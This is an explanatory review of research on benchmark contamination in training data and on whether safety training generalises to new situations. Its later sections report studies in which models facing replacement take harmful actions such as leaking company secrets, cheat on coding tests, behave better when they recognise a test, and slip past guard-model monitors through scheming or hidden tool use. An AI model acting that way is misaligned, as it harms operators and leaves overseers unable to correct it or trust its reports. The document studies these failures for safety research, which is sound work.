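Spiesberger and colleagues searched the public training data of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, for duplicates of questions from four test sets. They covered a random 1% of the pretraining text and all the fine-tuning data, about 260 gigabytes in total. The test sets were MBPP (short Python tasks), CodeForces (programming contest problems), MuSR (murder mysteries with two suspects) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles in which clues determine who owns what).

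The researchers converted every test question and every piece of training text into an embedding, then ranked the training texts by cosine similarity to each question. For MBPP and CodeForces, they took 100 texts per question from the closest 0.1% of each training dataset and had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each was a duplicate. Gemini 3 Pro then checked the pairs Flash labelled duplicates. Similarity alone wasn't enough to identify duplicates. Almost no pairs with a similarity below 0.35 were duplicates, but only 60% to 85% of pairs above 0.8 were.

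The researchers also labelled 190 items by hand. The first judge recognised at least 96% of the pairs they labelled as the same task. When the training problem was a more general version of the test problem, the judge missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs and 17% of the MBPP pairs. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of pairs in any non-duplicate category.

Every MBPP question and 76% of the CodeForces problems had at least one duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because the judge missed some duplicates and most of the pretraining data was not searched. The MBPP result is convincing because about 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts were duplicates, far more than the judge's errors could explain.

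The CodeForces figure is less certain. Across 468 problems and at least 46,800 pairs, the search confirmed only 1,150 duplicates. If the two judges together wrongly accepted one pair in a hundred, a problem with no duplicates among 100 texts would still have a 63% chance of appearing to have at least one. The hand check found no such errors among related or unrelated CodeForces pairs, but it covered only 46 of them. The closest text was a duplicate for 28% of the problems, and that lower figure depends much less on rare mistakes.

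Finding no duplicates in a sample is also weak evidence that the full pretraining data contains none. The search found no duplicates of MuSR questions, but if the full data contained 100 duplicates of a question, a random 1% sample would miss all of them 37% of the time.

The researchers also found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test puzzles word for word in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. The model's ZebraLogic score had risen from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, probably in part because it was trained on test puzzles. Olmo's developers have since corrected the error.

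### What counts as a duplicate

One MBPP task is to write a Python function that reverses only the vowels in a word, so that "leetcode" becomes "leotcede". The pretraining data contains a Java program from 2018 that does the same thing by working inwards from both ends of the word and swapping the vowels it finds. MBPP's own solution instead collects the vowels and then puts them back in reverse order. The two programs share almost no text, but anyone who understood the Java program could easily write the Python one.

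Other pairs are more debatable. Another MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of zeros and the number of ones in any stretch of a binary string. The search matched it with a request for the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. The same algorithm solves both if each zero counts as +1 and each one as −1, but noticing this is arguably most of the difficulty of the MBPP task.

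Spiesberger and colleagues count a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. Among the confirmed duplicates, 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of a sample of MBPP pairs had different problem statements but the same algorithm. These pairs resemble the maze and the railway in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, where SFT on the original problems brought no improvement on the same problems with new stories. A model may therefore gain nothing from training on this kind of duplicate.

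A near-copy in the training data can also contain a wrong answer. In one CodeForces problem, Alice and Bob take turns eating cakes, and each cake Alice eats must be tastier than all her previous ones. The fine-tuning data includes a close restatement of the problem, but the accompanying program doesn't count Alice's first cake, so if there is only one cake, it reports that she eats none. The judge still counted this pair as a duplicate because it compared the tasks rather than the solutions.

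### Gains from training on duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of test questions to measure their effect. They split each test in half, trained on copies or duplicates of one half (the "seen" questions), and tested the model on the original questions from both halves. They also gave it a control test from a related area. If scores rise on the unseen half but not on the control, they call the result shallow generalisation.

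They generated the duplicates for this experiment. For MuSR, they had a language model write new mysteries from the same underlying facts about means, motive and opportunity. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues or replaced categories, such as colours with shapes. For MBPP, they used reworded tasks and new Python solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out reasoning for the model to imitate. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, using the reworded puzzles as ZebraLogic's duplicates. The control tests were TrueDetective (detective stories), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HumanEval (Python tasks).

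| Test and control | Fine-tuning data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, TrueDetective | none | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | semantic duplicates | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| | similar texts, not duplicates | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic, ARC-Challenge | none | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | semantic duplicates | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
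| | similar texts, not duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP, HumanEval | none | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | similar texts, not duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points whether it trained on exact copies or new stories, and on both seen and unseen questions. Memorising the answers to particular questions can't explain this. The model seems to have learned Claude's way of working through murder mysteries. Claude scored 91.6%. When the researchers instead used reasoning from GPT-4.1 mini, which scored 84%, the fine-tuned model reached only about 82%.

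ZebraLogic is an exception, because training on semantic duplicates hardly helped. Training on puzzles that had been reworded, shuffled and given new categories all at once lowered scores by about 9 points. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect the combined changes made the training puzzles too different from the test puzzles. Many of the "unseen" puzzles had also been in Olmo 3's RL data, which makes this part of the experiment hard to interpret.

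MBPP is the other exception. Semantic duplicates raised scores by 7 points on the unseen half and by 12 on the HumanEval control. Going by the paper's standard errors, the HumanEval rise is just large enough to be unlikely to be chance, but the rise on unseen MBPP questions could be chance. An earlier draft, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the duplicates were varied enough to require some real generalisation. Exact copies mainly helped with the questions they copied.

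Training on texts that were merely similar to the test questions improved scores little or not at all, so a shared topic doesn't seem to be enough. For MuSR this comparison is weak, because even the closest texts had a similarity of only about 0.4.

These experiments give stronger evidence that gains spread within a test than that they don't spread beyond it. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so it might have become somewhat better at solving mysteries without its score showing it. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. Scores improved only on HumanEval, which was also the only control that closely resembled its test and on which the model was already competent.

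### The dose in ordinary training data

A fine-tuning set made entirely of duplicates isn't realistic, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tried a diluted version. They fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples, and then on the same set with 500 examples replaced by semantic duplicates or exact copies of MuSR questions, four for each of the 125 seen questions. After ten passes through the data, the models scored as follows on the unseen half of the questions.

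| Model | Ordinary data | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Fine-tuning on semantic duplicates of some test questions raised scores by 10 to 11 points on questions that had no duplicates in the fine-tuning data. Comparing scores on seen and unseen questions would easily reveal contamination by exact copies, because the two Qwen models got at least 99% of the seen questions right after training on them. The inflation from semantic duplicates would be much harder to notice, because the same models scored only 3 to 5 points higher on seen questions than on unseen ones.

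After five passes, the duplicates had made no difference to Olmo 3's performance on unseen questions. A gap appeared later, partly because the model trained on ordinary data got worse.

The experiment may also have used too many duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated the share from MBPP, reasoning that if 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts are duplicates, then so are 4 in every 10,000 texts overall. In the roughly 350 million texts they searched, that would be about 140,000 duplicates of every MBPP question, yet they also give a figure of tens to about a hundred. And because the training data included duplicates of all 125 questions at this rate, 5% of it consisted of murder mysteries like those in the test. Their search had found no such mysteries in Olmo 3's real data. The experiment shows that a modest share of test-like data can raise scores on unseen questions, but it doesn't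 measure how much of any released model's score comes from such data.

### Overlap in artificial languages

Overlap between training and test data can distort results even when the data is simple enough for researchers to count every match. In 2025, McCoy and Griffiths trained a recurrent network on thousands of small formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by rules. The network then seemed to learn new languages from a few examples about as well as a program that searches explicitly for simple rules. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) disputes this.

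They trained the network on each of 56 languages for longer than McCoy and Griffiths had, and tested it on a million strings per language. They then calculated what share of the test strings had also appeared in training. The network did best on languages where most of the test strings had appeared in training. The correlation between this overlap and the test loss was −0.75 with 10 training strings per language and −0.65 with 100.

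Overlap between the training and test strings explains why some complex languages looked easier than simple ones. In a language called A2en, each string is the letter "a" repeated 1, 2, 4, 8 or some higher power of two times. That rule is hard for many kinds of learner, but nearly 96% of the test strings were "a" or "aa", which were both in the training set. In the simpler language aABb, a string starts with "a", ends with "b" and has any mixture of the two letters in between. Its test set contained 13,717 different strings, of which the network had seen six.

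The correlation overstates the case somewhat. The test loss is the sum of two parts,

loss = H(P) + D_KL(P ‖ Q)

where P is the true distribution of strings and Q is the network's. The first part, H(P), is the entropy of the language, which no learner can reduce. Languages with a great variety of strings have high entropy and also little overlap, so even a perfect learner would show some negative correlation. But entropy doesn't change during training. Well and colleagues found that the test loss rose as training continued while the training loss fell, most clearly in languages with little overlap, and a perfect learner would not do that.

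They also tested whether the network could count, using strings of n "a"s followed by n "b"s. After training on 1,000 strings with n no higher than 16, it got a perfect score on McCoy and Griffiths' measure, which considers only the 25 most frequent strings. It predicted the end of the string correctly up to n = 38, but failed at every n from 39 to 1,000. A test on random strings from this language would hardly have revealed that failure, because only (2/3)^16, or about 0.15%, of them have an n above 16.

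The network did generalise to some extent. After training on 10 strings with n no higher than 4, it could count to 51. Its range was similar after 100,000 strings, when it could count to 45, so much of this ability probably came from the earlier training on other languages. Overlap explains why the ability seemed so complete, but not the ability itself.

### Hidden interpolation

Spiesberger and colleagues consider the objection to their project that a model's ability to handle unfamiliar problems may not matter if developers can gather training data for every common task, since almost anything a user asks will then resemble something in that data. They accept that gathering such data is a legitimate aim, but say that developers who pursue it should acknowledge that their tests no longer keep training and test data apart. They add that "even perfect hidden interpolation may not be practically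 equivalent to OOD generalization".

Interpolation is hidden when the training data is so large that nobody knows which examples the model is combining. Spiesberger and colleagues also mention a similar view of language models as "approximate retrievers", in which some outputs are blends of nearby training documents, weighted by similarity.

Whether a model has learned general rules or only interpolates between training examples matters when a request has few close neighbours in the training data, such as a question about a tax rule that came into force last week or a programming language that only one company uses. A model that has learned general rules for reading statutes or code should do about as well on these as on familiar cases of the same difficulty, while one that only interpolates should do worse as the number of useful neighbours falls. If a user's requests all have thousands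 of close neighbours, the distinction makes no practical difference.

Researchers could test this difference by comparing questions of equal difficulty that have many, few or no duplicates in the training data. Comparing all CodeForces problems with and without duplicates would be misleading, because easier problems are more likely to have them. Partial matches would complicate even a comparison that controlled for difficulty. The training data may contain no duplicate of "Push the cart" but a thousand sentences about pushing and a thousand about carts.

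### Results that no corpus contained

If nobody had solved a problem, its solution can't have been in the training data. In December 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. An internal Claude model proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace. Go Check Yourself (2026) rebuilt the computer-checkable proof in *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, and three separate proof checkers accepted it.

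Texts close to this question might well have suggested the wrong answer. Two mathematicians announced in 2013 that they had proved the answer was yes, then withdrew the proof, and two preprints from 2023 also claimed that the answer was yes. But mathematicians had known since the 1980s that the answer is no in the more general Banach spaces. Combining these documents might have led to either answer, but would not have produced a correct proof.

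*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that Claude read a construction from a recent OpenAI result while working on the invariant subspace problem, nine days before it found the proof. OpenAI's result concerned hyperinvariant subspaces, which every operator that commutes with the given one must also preserve. Ruling these out proves less, because an operator without them may still have ordinary invariant subspaces. Both constructions use blocks, but OpenAI's separates them with projections that commute with the operator, while Claude's joins copies of the same block through small perturbations.

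So the result was new, but nobody can say how far it was from known techniques. Replacing the projections with perturbations might be a small step that any specialist would have tried, or the idea that the field had lacked for decades. The measures of nearness don't help here. Low word overlap with earlier papers would be weak evidence that the ideas were different, and calculating compound divergence would require an agreed list of the parts of proofs. Even a complete search of Claude's training data would not be enough, since the model read at least one key source while it worked.

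Other recent results raise the same difficulty. Anthropic reports that Claude raised the lower bound on the share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros that lie on a particular line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Claude combined two recent lines of work with a paper from 2000, so the result is a new combination of known parts. After OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, it acknowledged the contribution of Spanish mathematicians, who told RTVE that the method was theirs (*El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles*, 2026). *Si la IA resuelve por sí sola problemas complejos* (El Comercio, 2026) reports the view that the solution showed no leap of creativity.

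Claude's reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis is even harder to place. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of computer-checked code and that nobody can yet explain why it works. It could rest on an entirely new idea or on a very large combination of existing ones.

Solutions to less famous problems need to be checked for novelty. Terence Tao has tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and 14 of them turned out to be in earlier papers, according to Novaknown. A list of open problems can also have soft contamination, because a solution may already be in the literature under another name.

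New theorems also can't replace near-OOD tests, because people hear about the successes but seldom learn how many attempts failed. Suppose a model finds a proof in one attempt out of 10,000. In 30,000 independent attempts, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one proof, which a proof checker can identify. The theorem would still be true and new, but the model's success rate on unfamiliar problems would be 0.01%. A near-OOD test measures that rate for a defined kind of change.

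Still, if "hidden interpolation" means retrieving and blending existing answers, it can't explain a correct proof that nobody had written. The term could also cover combining known techniques into a proof that settles an open problem, but it would then include the new combinations that Keysers and colleagues count as generalisation in their tests, so calling a result interpolation would no longer be a criticism.

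## Whether trained values and safety behaviour carry over to new situations

Safety training is harder to extend with new examples than training in mathematics or coding. Developers want a model to be honest, stay within its permissions and accept correction in every situation it meets, but they can't write examples of all of them. They also can't safely rehearse the most dangerous ones, such as a real chance to seize control of a power grid. Developers therefore train on ordinary or simulated situations, rely on generalisation for the rest, and test the model on situations that differ from its training in known ways.

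### Documents and rewards

Language models learn from many texts about AI, including stories in which AI turns against people. If a model learns from these texts how an AI behaves, documents about well-behaved AIs might improve its conduct. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested this on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents in which an AI faces a choice and acts well, and a second on 230,000 in which the AI acts badly. A third copy skipped this stage, called midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. All three then had the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

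The tests were at three distances from the documents. The nearest were multiple-choice questions about fictional AIs in similar situations, and there the copies ranked in the expected order. The differences were smaller on slightly more distant questions, based on an AI safety textbook. The two copies that had read documents scored about the same on five of seven chat tests, and each scored higher on one of the other two. In the furthest tests, the model acted as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks, and the three average scores did not differ significantly.

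With either kind of document, chat scores were at least as high as with no documents. OpenAI hypothesises that training a model on any text about AI misbehaviour may make the subject more salient to it and help it learn good behaviour during RL.

Another OpenAI team got much better results by rewarding good behaviour directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), generated conversations designed to test 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, in 12 fields. In one conversation, a director wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots before a visitor arrives in 50 minutes, and the change requires a risky software update. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer, and RL rewarded answers that met them. These conversations made up 5% of the RL data.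 The team also trained a comparison model on ordinary RL data only, using the same amount of computation.

On new conversations of the same kind, the comparison model scored 0.406 and the trait-trained model 0.607. The trait-trained model also did better on 44 of 53 tests built independently by others, and the mean gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. The error bars reflect variation between test items, not between training runs, so repeating the training might give somewhat different figures.

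Three further runs help to explain the gains:

- When the 5% consisted only of health conversations, the model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests outside health, with a mean gain of 11.3 points. One of these tests sets coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating, and the score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.
- When the 5% left out health and science, scores on health tests still improved.
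- When the conversations stayed the same but the rewards were for general helpfulness and following instructions, none of ten representative tests improved significantly. The gains therefore came from what the training rewarded, not just from the topics of the conversations.

The trait-trained model also refused more requests, 23.9% against 13.2% on the alignment tests and 2.7% against 1.5% in everyday chats. A model can score well on some safety tests just by refusing. But on questions that both models answered, the trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests, so refusals don't account for the result.

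Jagadeesh and colleagues discuss how far out of distribution these tests are. Correcting an invented medical citation and refusing to fake a test result in code have little in common on the surface, but both may depend on a general tendency towards honesty. The coding test is far from the health data in topic but may be near it in the trait involved. They regard this as part of their hypothesis that a few broad tendencies govern many kinds of good behaviour.

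The two OpenAI studies differ in several ways, and neither changed these factors one at a time, so they can't show why one succeeded and the other didn't. The documents described what other AIs did, while the rewards applied to the model's own answers. RL came after the documents and may have overridden their effect, whereas the trait conversations were part of the RL itself. The documents also covered a narrow set of fictional dilemmas. Training on a variety of fields can't be essential, since health conversations alone were enough, but training on a variety of traits may be.

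### Reasons before demonstrations

Documents have worked better in combination with demonstrations. A set of demonstrations can fit several values, and Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They first trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other's to a fondness for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same statements of these preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

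Like the sums that fit both plus and quus, the cheese preferences couldn't determine the rule. The documents supplied the prior assumption that did.

Li and colleagues also tried a more serious test, in which a model runs a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and has a chance to prevent this through harmful actions such as leaking company secrets. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations in which the model behaved well. The table shows how often each model took a harmful action.

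| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Qwen3-32B came close to zero without any documents when given far more demonstrations that included written reasoning. So the documents may mainly reduce how many demonstrations a model needs, at least on this test.

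The content of the documents also mattered. Models given only a list of rules sometimes reinterpreted a rule to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases, compared with 12% when the documents added more detailed rules and 2% when they explained the reasons for the original rules.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found a similar benefit from training Claude Sonnet 4 on reasons. They first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 scenarios much like the test, in which the AI always declined to do wrong. This lowered the rate of harmful behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%.

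They then trained on conversations much less like the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The model itself has no tools and nothing at stake. Three million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, and the advice-trained model also did better on a broader set of automated audits. Training on good behaviour in near-copies of the test improved the test score but not the audit results, much like the shallow generalisation that Spiesberger and colleagues found with ordinary benchmarks.

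The advice worked partly because of the last step in preparing it, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely. Without that step, the rate of harmful behaviour was 19% instead of about 1%, so distance alone doesn't explain the result.

### When demonstrations contradict the documents

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions under which training on documents stops working. They invented a world in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter that shares the work fairly, and another described dispatchers who hire the cheapest crew. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both policies chose the same crew.

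In cases where the policies conflicted, the version of the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time. When the fine-tuning was repeated with 164 of the examples (2%) changed so that the right answer was the cheapest crew and not the charter's choice, the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, the two versions knew the charter equally well and endorsed it about equally often, so asking them about their values would not have revealed the difference.

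The 164 changed examples were the only ones that distinguished the two policies, and all of them favoured price, so a learner looking for a policy that fits all its training data should choose price. Baines and colleagues call the effect of the documents brittle, but the documents seem to influence which policy the model learns when the demonstrations fit both, and to have much less effect when the demonstrations favour one. This is still a problem for developers, because training data contains mistakes, and a small number that all favour the same policy could determine what a model learns.

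The documents also helped less with rules that the training data never showed being followed. The charter had seven clauses, and another fine-tuning set demonstrated five of them. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two clauses 53% of the time after training on documents about the charter, compared with 19% after training on unrelated text. The gain was smaller when the documents described those two clauses without showing AIs following them.

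The effect of charter documents also depended on the fine-tuning method. In a Gemma 4 model, they raised the rate of following the charter by 34 points after SFT, but by only 8 after RL without written reasoning. This fits OpenAI's finding that the effect of documents fades during later training. But Kutasov and colleagues report that the improvements from their documents persisted through RL. The studies used different documents, models and RL tasks, and most of the charter results come from a single training run per condition.

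Documents can even have the opposite of the intended effect. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used them to try to stop a bad habit learned in later RL from spreading to a model's other behaviour. The model expressed the intended belief, even when challenged, but the habit spread more widely than it did without the documents. The same technique worked when the documents linked two things the model had not associated before. Overriding an association from pretraining seems harder than adding a new one.

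### From small stakes to enormous ones

A test of attitudes to risk can change mainly the amount at stake, whereas a move from chat to email agents changes many things at once. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to prefer, for example, a guaranteed $40 to a 50% chance of $100. If such an AI turned out to have bad aims, people might be able to pay it to cooperate, because it would prefer a probable modest payment to a small chance of seizing vast resources. But developers can afford to train it only on small gambles, so the proposal depends on the preference carrying over to enormous ones.

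Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested this with a precise target. An agent with the intended preferences values a gain of x dollars at

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

and chooses the option with the highest average value. For an even chance of $100 or nothing, the average is −(0.5e⁻¹ + 0.5) ≈ −0.684, which equals the value of a certain $38. The agent therefore takes a certain $40 but prefers the gamble to a certain $30.

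The training gambles had prizes of up to $100, and the largest test prizes were 98 orders of magnitude greater. At the largest stakes, Qwen3-8B chose the safe option about 2% of the time before training and about 70% after supervised fine-tuning on small gambles. The rate was 52% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 39% when the researchers instead adjusted the model's internal activations as it ran. Models of other sizes and from other developers showed similar effects.

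The largest stakes may be an easier test than they appear. Under this formula, $1,000 is already worth almost as much as any larger prize, because e⁻¹⁰ is only about 0.00005. If every option offers either more than $1,000 or nothing, the target agent picks the option most likely to pay. A model could therefore do well by always choosing the likelier prize. This shortcut fails on smaller amounts, where the target agent prefers a 75% chance of $600 to a certain $5. The benchmark includes a separate set of questions to catch such excessive caution.

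Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing the safe option 70% of the time is too low a rate for a safeguard. If each choice were independent, a model with that rate would have less than a 3% chance of choosing the safe option ten times in a row.

Models without this special training can also change their attitude to risk as the stakes rise. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 valued gambles at about 5% less than their average payout at the lowest stakes, and about 15% less at $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10 and discounted gambles by about 8% at the top of the range. Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed close to neutral throughout. An investor who tested one of the first three models with a small sum would therefore be misled about how it would manage a large one.

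### Monitors for unfamiliar failures

Developers can also run a second model, called a guard model, that flags bad behaviour in the first. The guard model has to generalise to failures that its training did not cover. This is hard to test with commercial guard models because they were trained on vast collections of known failures, and outsiders can't tell which failures are new to them.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided this problem by training their own guard models. Their benchmark, MOOD, provides 85,164 training conversations that deliberately exclude seven kinds of failure. The researchers used a language model to check samples of the training data for the excluded failures. It usually flagged less than 1% of conversations, and most of those were false positives. The pretraining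 text may still describe such failures, so the test cases are out-of-distribution only relative to the safety training.

They then combined each guard model with detectors based on Mahalanobis distance and perplexity, so that a conversation could raise an alarm by looking either unsafe or unfamiliar. The combined score is

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ · S_OOD(x)

They chose the weight λ using only failures of the familiar kind, and set the alarm threshold so that 1% of familiar, safe conversations would raise an alarm. The table shows recall, the percentage of bad conversations that raised an alarm, for monitors built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

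| Kind of failure | Guard model | With Mahalanobis distance | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar from training | 90.8 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Extreme flattery and agreement | 49.9 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Prompts that get round restrictions | 46.3 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| False claims about tools | 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
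| Insecure code | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Average | 38.8 | 44.8 | 45.7 |

Average recall rose from 39% to 45% when the familiar failures are included. On the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, it rose from 31% to 38% with Mahalanobis distance and to 39% with both detectors. Even the best monitors missed nearly all the insecure code and false claims about tools. A false claim may contain only a few unusual words, which barely affect the average perplexity of a long conversation.

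The detectors also flag harmless inputs that are unfamiliar. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them, but the version with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut this to 7.6% with no loss of recall. This fix needed little data, but a developer would have to notice each new kind of harmless input and make a similar fix.

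More varied training data was only a partial substitute for the detectors. For each kind of failure, Feng and colleagues trained one guard model on the other six kinds together and compared it with six guard models, each trained on one of those kinds. The single model caught many more cases of scheming and hidden tool use than the six caught between them. For most of the other failures, the two approaches caught about the same number.

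### Models that recognise a test

If a model learns from a few emails that its operators plan to replace it and that it has the means to stop them, it may well conclude that someone invented the situation. Researchers call this ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness". If the model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, the result won't show how it would behave otherwise.

Evaluation awareness can also make a useless intervention look effective. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it recognises as tests and 10% of those it takes to be real. If it recognises 80% of the test scenarios, the measured rate of misbehaviour will be 2.8%. Training that raises recognition to 95% will lower the measured rate to about 1.5%, although the model is no safer in real use. OpenAI says future studies of midtraining should control for this effect.

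Researchers have tried to reduce the chance that models recognise a test. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models couldn't have read about it, though they might still have found it contrived. In case studies of simulated deployments, Anthropic mostly chose transcripts in which the model did not mention being tested, but acknowledged that this is far from enough to rule out that the model knew.

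Real conversations offer a stronger check because they contain fewer signs of a test. Sixteen of the 53 tests in Jagadeesh and colleagues' study used data from real use of OpenAI's products, and the trait-trained model did better on 14 of them. The mean gain on those 16 was 3.6 points, which implies a mean of about 11.5 on the other 37. Evaluation awareness could explain that difference, but the two groups of tests also measure different behaviour and may leave different amounts of room for improvement. The gain on real conversations is still evidence that the training did more than teach the model to recognise tests.

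### Behaviour tied to the training format

Safety training can also produce a model that behaves well only in conversations like its training examples. Nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training consisted of chats without tools. When Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions to those chats and varied the opening instructions, harmful behaviour in agent tests fell substantially, although no training request required the tools. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved much better in a test of research sabotage when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had another name.

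The opposite error is to apply a trained behaviour everywhere. A Google DeepMind team (2026) wanted Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so it trained the model on generated conversations that showed this behaviour. The model then asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Each conversation was reasonable by itself, but asking was the right response in too many of them. Clear requests were a region of Herd's map that the training data hardly covered.

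Format can also distort comparisons between training methods. If every training example begins with the same instruction and the test omits it, the model may show much less of the trained behaviour because the cue is missing. A researcher who added the instruction to prevent a bad habit might then attribute the effect to what the instruction says, when any fixed sentence would have produced it. Training another copy of the model with an irrelevant instruction would help separate the two explanations.

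Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tested the effect of format directly. They took models trained on Zhang and colleagues' gambles, which list options with numerical probabilities, and changed one feature of the task at a time. Some tests had the model act through a tool or make the choice as part of a larger piece of work. Others replaced the numbers with words such as "likely", or removed the list and asked the model to divide a budget. They compared these models with versions that had learned a written description of a risk-averse character and had never trained on lists of options with numerical probabilities.

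On the two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time across the four changes, compared with 46% to 57% for the models trained on gambles. This somewhat overstates the advantage of character training, because each of its figures is for the best of 12 versions. On the two Gemma models, training on gambles worked as well as character training or better.

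When there was no list of options, the models trained on gambles often still answered in their training template and put the whole budget on the risky choice. The larger character-trained Gemma model answered without calculating and was always too cautious on gambles close to the point where the target agent would be indifferent.

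## Predicting behaviour on unseen data from other tests and from the model's internals

Developers can test a model on only a few kinds of shift, but it will encounter many others in use. A near-OOD score is therefore most useful if it also predicts how the model will handle untested shifts. Researchers have tried to predict this from scores on other tests and from the model's internal activity on familiar data.

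### Test sets that were too easy

Data from a different source doesn't always make a demanding test. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that researchers had mostly chosen OOD test sets by popularity. For sentiment analysis, researchers commonly trained on film reviews from one website and tested on film reviews from another. The average embeddings of the two collections had a cosine similarity of 0.85.

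Yuan and colleagues then trained a T5 model on Amazon product reviews and tested it on several collections.

| Test set | Content | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | product reviews | 1.00 | 90.9% |
| DSC | product reviews | 0.86 | 95.6% |
| DynaSent | sentences chosen or written to mislead models | 0.57 | 47.4% |
| Yelp | customer reviews | 0.49 | 89.3% |
| IMDb | film reviews | 0.37 | 92.7% |
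| SST | sentences from film reviews | 0.34 | 75.2% |
| SemEval | tweets | 0.25 | 49.9% |

The model did better on IMDb than on new Amazon reviews, partly because IMDb has no neutral reviews. A researcher who tested the model only on IMDb might have concluded that it could handle almost any text, but it got half the tweets wrong. Embedding similarity would not have reliably predicted where the model would fail, since DynaSent is closer to the Amazon reviews than IMDb is.

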